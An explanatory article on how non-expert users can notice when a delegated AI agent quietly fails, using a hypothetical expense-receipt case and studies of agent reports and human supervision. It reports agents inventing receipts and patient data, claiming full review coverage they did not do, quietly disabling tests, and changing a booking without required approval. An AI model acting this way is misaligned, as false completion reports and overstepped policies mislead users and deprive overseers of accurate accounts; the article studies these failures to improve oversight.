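# How non-expert users notice when a delegated AI agent has quietly gone off task

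## Delegating to an agent, and what going off task quietly means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as a web browser, files or an email account. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer, whereas an agent given a goal plans and carries out the steps itself, and may have sent a letter or placed an order by the time the user looks again. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes two parts of an agent. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) turns the goal into steps, and an "action layer" carries them out through whatever software the user has connected.

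Coding was an early use for agents, but in the autumn of 2026 two large companies began offering them to the general public. Meta launched its agent, Muse, on September 8, and *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as "Built for Everyone". A month and a half later, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates how many people use Muse. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people a week were giving it at least one prompt. OpenAI first offered its agents, called Dots, to people paying $100 a month, and extended them to the $20 plan on December 2, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*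 gives examples from everyday home life. A Dot might notice that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. Someone who uses a Dot this way will probably never read the store's policy, and not having to read it is much of the appeal.

### What the user hands over, and what comes back

Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to decide how to reach it. It can include access to the user's accounts. Dots, for instance, can sign in to websites with passwords from ChatGPT's password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The larger part of what the user hands over is discretion. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) argues that users cannot avoid this, because a request in ordinary language never spells out exactly how to do the job. The agent interprets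 the request, chooses the actions, and decides how to describe them to the user.

In return the user normally gets approval prompts, a trace and a final report.

An approval prompt asks the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. In Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worried people would start approving by reflex if they had to approve every small step. Muse therefore requires approval for sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorized them. That seems sensible, but a prompt only settles whether the agent may do something, so an agent can type a false entry into a spreadsheet it already has permission to edit without triggering one.

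The trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, as shown to the user. Muse works in a browser that the user can watch, and it keeps an audit trail, according to Gear Live (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer office tasks, as something users can follow and redirect while it runs. Many users may not do so, however, because traces get long quickly. Passi and Singh recount a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

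That leaves the final report, in which the agent tells the user what it did. It is short and in plain language, so it is the natural thing to read. But the agent writes it, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that most test runs that left work undone ended in a misleading report. The end state is the actual condition of the files, accounts or orders after the agent has finished. Unlike the report, it isn't sent to the user, who has to go and look at it.

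### Two hundred receipts

Suppose a shop owner has a spreadsheet with 200 expense lines and needs a receipt for each one before the accountant files the tax return. The receipts are scattered across a mailbox and a folder of phone photos. The owner connects both to an agent and asks it to match every line to its receipt and enter the receipt number next to it. The agent finds 180 receipts, but the other 20 aren't there. For those lines, it makes up receipt numbers, with dates and amounts that fit, and reports "all 200 matched".

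| | What the owner sees | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Two requests, to read the mailbox and to edit the spreadsheet | The agent did both, within its permissions |
| Trace | A long list of searches, opened attachments and edited cells | 180 entries follow an opened receipt, 20 follow a search that found nothing |
| Spreadsheet | 200 rows, each with a receipt number | 180 numbers belong to a real receipt, 20 belong to none |
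| Final report | "All 200 matched" | The agent matched 180 |

The invented rows may look tidier than the real ones, because a real receipt sometimes differs from the bank record by a tip or a conversion fee.

The shop owner is hypothetical, but researchers already test agents on similar jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long tasks for agents that operate a computer, includes an expense claim in which the agent must find receipts and tickets in an inbox, check them against a bank account and fill in a reimbursement form. In the run that the paper traces, the agent is still looking up the employee number at step 139.

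### Deviations, shortcuts and inventions

An agent deviates when it does something other than what the user asked for or agreed to, including going beyond the scope of the task. The shop owner's agent would deviate if it also deleted duplicate emails while it was in the mailbox. Mittal and colleagues collected complaints about agents from eight Reddit communities, weighted heavily toward coding, and paraphrase one user's experience as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." They count this as a failure even when the result is fine, because the user also had expectations about how the work would be done.

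A shortcut satisfies the apparent measure of success without doing the work that the measure stands for. For the shop owner, the apparent measure is a full column, and an agent could fill it by attaching one supermarket receipt to six different lines. In a subtler case, researchers in the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the final figures fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the problem only when they went back over the agent's procedure. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another batch of flies,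 the same method could easily have produced wrong numbers as well. The researchers missed the problem at first even though they were specialists reviewing a task they had designed themselves.

Fabricated completion goes further, in that the agent invents results or records to make unfinished work look finished. The 20 receipt numbers are an example. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) documents a more alarming one. An agent was told to download a medical record from a particular source. When the download failed, the agent invented a complete and medically plausible set of patient data, analyzed it, and presented the resulting clinical recommendation as finished work.

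Finally, overclaiming is reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. It often accompanies fabrication, but an agent can overclaim without fabricating anything, as it would have here if it had left 20 cells blank and still reported "all 200 matched". The owner would then have had a decent chance of spotting the gaps.

Going off task quietly differs from an honest mistake, where the agent does the work but gets something wrong, such as reading 18.50 on a smudged receipt as 13.50 and attaching it to the wrong line. It also differs from a failure that the agent reports openly, such as "I matched 180 lines and found no receipt for these 20." *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "honest failure" for cases where the agent acknowledges that it could not complete the task. In a "false success", the agent asserts completion while the end state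 shows otherwise, as when an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card and the database contains no refund. With an honest failure, the shop owner gets a list of 20 suppliers to chase instead of a tax file with 20 missing receipts that nobody knows about.

### Silent means silent to the user

A silent failure is a departure from the request that nothing in the user's normal view reveals. A visible failure comes with a signal, such as an error message or a failed test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built on this distinction. Its coding agent sometimes produced faulty code that passed the checks provided, and sometimes faulty code that failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem. In both cases the code was open on the participant's screen. A failure can therefore be silent even when the user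 can see the evidence, as long as nothing draws their attention to it. This is why the invented receipts are still a silent failure, even though the shop owner's trace shows 20 fruitless searches.

This definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent. Researchers often choose names that suggest intent. Mittal and colleagues, for example, classify shortcuts as "deceptive optimization", but their definition covers any agent that exploits the task or its setting to appear to succeed without fulfilling the real objective. The shop owner sees only a number in a cell, whether the agent misread a digit or invented a receipt, and could discover either problem by opening the receipt.

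A fair objection to leaving intent out is that intent affects what the user should do next. A user who finds one invented receipt has reason to doubt all 199 other rows, much more so than a user who finds one misread digit. But users face that question only after they have found a problem.

Whether an agent goes off task quietly depends on what the user can understand as well as what they can see. A programmer will understand a warning about a failed test, but it may mean nothing to a shop owner. A non-expert user can say what they want but lacks the skill to judge how the agent did the work. Who counts as a non-expert depends on the task, so a lawyer is a non-expert on code and a programmer is usually one on tax.

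Researchers sometimes classify a person as a non-expert in general, rather than at a particular task. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) had nontechnical users in mind when they watched 31 people try two commercial agents. They found that the agents presumed trust they had not earned and sent people too many messages. This is useful evidence about newcomers, but being new to agents is different from being unable to judge their work. Among the 36 people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, those with stronger Python skills resolved more of the silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Only six of the 36 were Python beginners, so this is just a hint that non-experts should be defined by their skill at the task.

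The 73 people whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed used agents frequently, and 45% of them worked in software engineering, so their experience applies only partly to the shop owner. But the shop owner knows which suppliers the shop buys from, and a programmer wouldn't know that from programming skill alone.

### Four steps to noticing

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their participants from surface checks to checks relevant to the task, then to detecting the fault, and then to fixing it. Someone who gets a finished job back first needs a reason to look at all. Noticing therefore takes four steps, from having a reason to look to detecting the fault, and the shop owner can fail at any of them.

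1. The owner needs a reason to look. A full spreadsheet and a cheerful report supply none. One of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to paying little attention to an agent's work unless something was going wrong.
2. The owner has to choose a check that could reveal the fault. Counting the filled rows cannot do it, and neither can adding up the amounts, since the agent made the invented entries fit. Looking up the actual receipt can, provided the owner picks one of the 20 bad rows.
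3. The owner has to read the result correctly. Say the owner searches the mailbox for the receipt on row 187 and finds nothing. They may conclude that they have stumbled on an invented receipt, or that they must have filed that one somewhere else.
4. The owner has to act in time. On the day the agent finishes, 20 missing receipts mean an afternoon of emails to suppliers. After the accountant has filed the return they mean a correction, and perhaps an awkward conversation with the tax office.

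Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. An owner who gets through each of the four steps four times out of five, given that they reached it, would catch about 41% of silent failures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41) and miss more than half. An owner who has a reason to look only one time in ten will catch at most one silent failure in ten, however good the later checks are.

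The available controls tend to help users with the last step, intervening. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into this step, and less into helping users see or understand what the agent was doing. A shop owner who mistakenly believes that all 200 receipts are there has little reason to press a pause button.

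## How an agent's report comes to differ from its work

The shop owner believes that all 200 receipts are there, based on a single line in the final report. A till receipt is a printout of what the till registered, but a language model writes a report the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text from whatever is in its context: the request, the results its tools have returned, and its own earlier messages. The record of the work is among those inputs, but nothing in the process guarantees that the report will match it.

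Agents often make false claims about work they really did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers in real sessions, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69% overstated what the agent's work had achieved. For example, one developer kept getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and told the developer that this "ensures tables exist". But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors.

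Some of the claims agents conceded were small slips. One agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported a total of fourteen. The sessions also all come from software development, so the 37% isn't an estimate for expense sheets or travel bookings.

A report sometimes describes the work as the model would expect it to be. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes a small test in which researchers gave a model a file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the file, its report restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change. The report also said that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one that lacked a justification. The researchers' tentative interpretation is that the model recognizes a familiar argument and reconstructs it instead of checking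 the one in the file.

### When "success" means only that the tool ran

An agent's only evidence of what its actions achieved is what its tools return, which can be very little. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tested agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, describes one that had to save a Word document as a PDF. Each step it took worked, including finding the export option and selecting PDF, but it never clicked the final Save button, so no PDF was created.

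Tools can also return a success status when they have found nothing. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited a connector to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials. For trials without posted results, the website displays "No Results Posted", but the connector returned a success status and an empty field. An agent using another register misjudged whether it had all the results because they came in pages. The shop owner's agent could make the same mistake if the mailbox returned only the first page of matching emails.

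In other cases the message is accurate, but the agent reads too much into it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the summary line, which showed how many files were checked and that the checker had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line confirmed that the check had run but not that the files were free of errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

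An agent can catch its own mistakes by rereading a record after changing it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose stored experience of a tool had gone out of date. In one set of 350 runs, 184 used the outdated method and never reread the record, and 183 of those failed. Another 97 started the same way but did reread it, and 94 of them succeeded. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't controlled, because the agents chose whether to reread. The failed runs gave the user almost no sign of trouble. With complete documentation available, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a reply that sounded as if the task was done, judging by a simple count of words (some like "done" or "updated", and none like "failed" or "sorry").

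*Outcome Monitors* (2026) also provides experimental evidence that missing signals cause failures. When a detector spotted silent tool failures and added a warning to the tool's reply, completed workflows rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. Agents with and without the warnings had already been told to inspect unexpected results, so general advice to be careful had not been enough. However, the warning also listed substitute tools, which may explain part of the gain. The experiment measured whether agents finished the work, but not how honestly they reported failures.

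### Looking in the database

Microsoft built a test environment called ThinkingBox to compare what agents tell people with the resulting state of the system. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveler asking for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and confirms that it has added the request, but the special-requests field stays empty, which the traveler discovers at check-in.

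*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 507 tasks from online retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of staff support. A second AI model plays the customer, and every attempt starts from the same database. When the conversation ends, a program checks the end state, and the agent fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. The agent may take any route to the right result.

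In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, twelve models attempted each task 20 times, and 79,853 of the 121,680 runs failed. Of the failed runs, 67% looked complete by three signals: the agent's last message indicated that it had finished, it had used at least one tool that changes records, and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. In 99% of the failures, the database differed from what it should have been. A field held a wrong value in 78%, the agent had made a change nobody asked for in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25% (a run could have more than one of these faults).

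The two-thirds figure in ThinkingBox measures how often users can't see a failure, whether or not the agent said anything false. In one task, a traveler wants to swap a suite for a deluxe room on a $1,450 booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, one model made the change without approval and truthfully told the traveler it was done. The traveler had no way of seeing that the agent had violated the policy.

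On average across the models, about 80% of failures began with a tool error, an unmet condition or an empty search that the agent didn't recover from. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The shop owner's 20 fruitless searches would fall in this group. Microsoft cautions that these labels reflect what the trace shows and don't prove a root cause.

ThinkingBox shows that one good result from an agent is weak evidence about the next. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate in Microsoft's comparison, at 67% of attempts, but it passed only 241 of the 507 tasks all 20 times. Because the customers and records in ThinkingBox are synthetic, it can't show how many real people would have been fooled.

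### Twelve models and a pile of files

An agent can write a false report even when its tools work. OverclaimBench, the test suite in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), gives agents tedious but feasible jobs with working tools. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, by contrast, deliberately blocked the task.

There are five jobs, and each ends in a one-page brief:

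- planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents
- vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off
- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the security of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)

The agent's task is to review the material and report how it scoped the review. Nothing in the prompt encourages it to hide anything.

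To find out what an agent had read, the researchers identified the lines unique to each file. If any of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, they counted the whole file as read. This method is generous to the agent, since one line out of hundreds is enough, and a program can apply it to the transcript without any judgment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final reply and saved report with the list of unread files. It sorted incomplete reviews into those that disclosed the gap, those that didn't mention it, and those that claimed full coverage. The researchers call the last two kinds misleading.

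Eight of the twelve models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and the other four, whose weights are public, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did every job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unread, and 622 of those reviews (80.4%) were misleading.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Left gap unmentioned | Admitted gap | Misleading |
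|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
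| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |

Grok-4.6 mostly didn't mention that it had left material unread. Claude Opus 5 always said something about how much it had covered, but what it said was false more often than not. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material were roughly as likely to claim full coverage as agents that had read almost all of it.

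The researchers had also planted between one and four serious defects in each job, such as a leak of customer data to a vendor. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Unread files explain most of this difference. When an agent had seen every line needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time, and otherwise only 2% of the time. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would know that the review was incomplete, while readers of a false claim of full coverage would not.

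These figures come from only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably bring out the behavior. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may bias the results against it. A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. The figures therefore apply to long, repetitive reviews rather than to everything agents do, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra weren't among the twelve tested. The shop owner's job is also a long, repetitive review, which is a reason for concern. But no human read these reports, so the study doesn't show how many users would have believed them.

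### Accounts at second hand

Everything in an OverclaimBench job fits in the model's context at once, so running out of room can't explain why those agents skipped files. In longer work, it may add to the problem. When a session outgrows the context, the software may replace its older parts with a summary, or a new session may start from notes left by the last one. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming a job depends on such records, so a false claim in them can spread into later work. If the notes on the shop owner's job included "receipts matched", an agent in a later session would have no reason to revisit the 20 failed searches. Detail could plausibly get lost this way, but these studies don't measure how often that produces a false report.

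Detail can disappear when one agent relies on another. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a developer's audio program was silent. A second agent, asked to assess the problem, suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the first agent told the developer flatly that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had isolated the cause.

Many agents now split large jobs among subagents, which are further agents that do part of the work and report back to the main one. As *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

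OverclaimBench tested the effect of subagents in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the average share of files read rose from 87% to 97%, the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 50% to 70%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

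By these figures, a user would get fewer misleading reports with subagents, about 183 in 600 runs instead of 276. But a user whose review was incomplete would be less likely to be told. The rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models, since the GPT models had already been misleading in over 90% of incomplete reviews without subagents. The experiment doesn't show why the share rose. Perhaps the main agent accepts a subagent's "done" without checking, as in Anthropic's description, but the researchers didn't test that.

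### What training rewards

None of this explains why a model would write "all 200 matched" when its own context contains 20 searches that found nothing. The most common explanation is training. Developers have people, programs or other models grade a model's work, then reinforce whatever scores well. If the grader sees little beyond the final report, a convincing account of unfinished work can score as well as finished work, and "I found 180 of 200" may score worse than "all done".

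OverclaimBench also suggests a more innocent explanation. The training tasks may have been easy enough that models always did what they reported. Nothing in training would then have taught them the difference between finishing and saying they had finished, and the difference would show up only on long or dull jobs. The paper presents both explanations as possibilities and tests neither.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which found that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, but they were still misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Either the training didn't carry over from impossible tasks to merely tedious ones, or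 the graders were only part of the cause. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it saw in coding traffic, and Anthropic now scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude 5 models.

Yang and colleagues cite a more direct demonstration from Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return. During training, it learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. Its grades went up, but its predictions became no more accurate. This shows that training can produce empty assurances, although the model was simulating tools rather than reporting to a user.

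Microsoft instead trained Qwen3.8-27B on tasks from outside its own benchmark, with a reward that depended mostly on whether the final records were right. The number of benchmark tasks passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, and the model stopped changing the suite booking without approval. What the grader checks clearly affects how well the agent works, but these results don't show whether it also makes the agent more candid about the work it still gets wrong.

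### Whether the model knows

These reports are lies only if the model knows they are false, and there is little evidence on whether it does. OverclaimBench defines overclaiming in a way that avoids having to settle this. The contradicting evidence was in the agent's context every time, and agents can admit the gap, as they did in about a fifth of incomplete reviews. But a model can have something in its context without using it, as the runs that "corrected" the faulty proof suggest.

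The developer with the missing database tables had a similar experience. The agent discovered that its code discarded every instruction only when it reexamined the code after the developer complained. It seems more likely that nobody had checked the agent's claim than that the agent was hiding the problem. This is only one case, though. Yang and colleagues chose their disputed claims from conversations in which the agent eventually conceded, so those claims can't show how often an agent knew about the problem from the start.

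Some agents seem to know that their report differs from their work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. The severe cases include agents that falsely claimed approval from review agents, and agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. The agents that disabled tests had written down the reason not to, so it is hard to believe that this was a simple oversight.

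The 2% and the 37% from Yang and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because the first counts sessions with severe cases and the second counts reports with any unsupported claim. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that most false reports are claims the agent never checked, and that far fewer are claims it had reason to know were false.

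## How people supervise agents in practice, and which failures they report

When an agent's report doesn't match its work, the user usually has to catch the difference. The best evidence on how users do this comes from programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for developers in early 2026, and that no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers are unusually well equipped to supervise an agent, because they can read its work, run it and compare it with the previous version. A shop owner checking 200 receipts has fewer tools, so most people will probably supervise agents less closely than programmers do.

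### Before, during and after

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used agents every day. They found four forms of oversight work:

- **A priori control.** Before handing over any task, the developer sets limits, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- **Co-planning.** The developer and the agent work out a plan together and cut the job into small pieces.
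- **Real-time monitoring.** The developer watches the agent work and steps in if necessary.
- **Post hoc review.** The developer examines the result and corrects it.

The first two happen before the agent starts work, so they can prevent failures but don't help anyone notice one. Monitoring could help people notice, but the developers rarely did it, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was often because of an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long. That sign wouldn't help the shop owner, because an agent can make up a receipt faster than it can find the real one.

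The developers didn't watch the agent work because, for serious work, they mostly gave it small jobs that took a minute or less, so they could simply wait for the result. They therefore had to do nearly all their checking in the final review, which they found hard because they hadn't written the code and understood it less well than their own. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts too. One developer approved every line of code that went into a larger system. Another, who was building throwaway prototypes, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

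To keep up, the developers relied on four rules of thumb:

1. If the plan is good, the work will be good.
2. If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
3. A quick look at the output and the agent's summary will reveal any problems.
4. On unfamiliar ground, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The fourth rule covers the developer who shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when the agents agreed.

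Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read, which seems fair. But none of the four would help the shop owner. The plan ("find each receipt and copy its number") would be flawless. An expense sheet has no test suite, and the closest thing to one is a full column, which the agent faked. The invented rows would look fine at a glance. Developers fall back on the fourth rule when a project moves into an area they don't know, but non-experts face that situation every time.

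In these interviews, 17 people described their own habits, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They were interviewed in the summer of 2025, when agents handled shorter jobs than they do now. The interviews can't show how many faults people missed while using these rules of thumb.

Usage data confirm that people focus on the early part of a job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Leaving the second kind of decision to the agent also gives it the opportunity to take shortcuts.

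### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, found that people let Claude Code run without approving each action more often as they gained experience with it. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

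Anthropic found that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, supervision becomes more targeted with experience. The rise in interruptions supports this, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. Most turns are also short (the median was around 45 seconds), so even a user who lets the agent run can check the result soon afterward.

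A more worrying interpretation is that experienced users supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even they let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. This is weak evidence of less supervision, because someone can watch a turn closely and find no reason to step in.

A newcomer who dislikes a proposed action can decline it at the approval prompt, but someone using auto-approval gets no prompt and has to interrupt. Part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may therefore be the same objections made in a different way. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

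In the same study, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can evidently accompany better results, so their number is a poor measure of supervision quality. But in data from Anthropic's developer service, a human was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds. The drop is understandable, because approving every step gets less practical as steps multiply, but it means people supervise complex tasks less closely even though more can go wrong in them.

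*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project, a style known as vibe coding. Vibe coders kept 65% of what the agent produced, compared with 56% for developers who shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues note that vibe coders may have kept more because the agent's work better suited what they wanted, or because they scrutinized it less.

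Their security scan supports the second explanation. Vibe-coded work introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per saved line as code that the developer and agent wrote together. If vibe coders had kept more code because it was better, we would expect it to have fewer. Still, people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, and the scan doesn't measure other faults.

Both readings are probably right about some users. To decide which is right about most of them, we would need to know how many faults were present in each group's sessions and how many each group caught, and neither dataset includes these counts. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before releasing it. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, the move from approving steps to stepping in when needed may be slower or look different,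 which matters a lot for non-experts.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans have run in "auto mode" since August 14 unless the user had chosen another default. In this mode, an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests.

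Newcomers' agents now start with roughly the freedom that experienced users once granted after hundreds of sessions, so auto-approval is a much weaker sign of how much a user trusts the agent than it used to be. Newcomers also lack the practice that may have taught those experienced users when to step in.

### Why an interruption isn't a detected failure

It is tempting to treat interruptions as a count of the times a user caught the agent going wrong. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason, and sorted Claude's own stops in the same way:

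| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
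| To change what they were asking for | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first group of interruptions clearly includes caught mistakes, and it mixes them with information that the user had neglected to provide.

People also interrupt web-browsing agents without having detected a failure, either because they notice a gap in their own request or because they want to prevent a mistake. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes participants who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and often didn't think to specify a brand until they saw it doing something they didn't want. Others took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly if a mistake would have been hard to undo.

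Users notice many failures without interrupting the agent. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, developers interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed, so interruptions made up only about one in eleven objections. A silent failure is especially unlikely to prompt an interruption, because the agent looks just as busy when it invents a receipt as when it finds a real one.

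The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues, whose data also come mostly from Claude Code, found that agents rarely stop to ask. These findings can both be true, because users interrupt so few turns that an agent can ask more often than they interrupt and still ask rarely.

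Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude's five most common reasons for stopping mostly concern what it needs to continue, such as a decision, a password or a test result. None of them clearly covers the kind of stop that would have helped the shop owner, in which the agent said that it couldn't find receipt number 181.

### What users complain about

Some users write about the failures they notice. Mittal and colleagues gathered 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out the failures. It found 6,623 instances in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted these instances into 23 categories and called the classification MANDATE.

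The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was an agent that kept running without getting anywhere, which is hard to miss. Next came three categories that are closer to going off task quietly:

- **Instruction violation** (13.0%): the agent ignored an explicit instruction.
- **Execution deviation** (11.5%): the agent departed from the expected procedure, such as a plan the user had approved.
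- **Execution misrepresentation** (10.3%): the agent gave a false account of what it had done.

Shortcuts made up only 1.9%.

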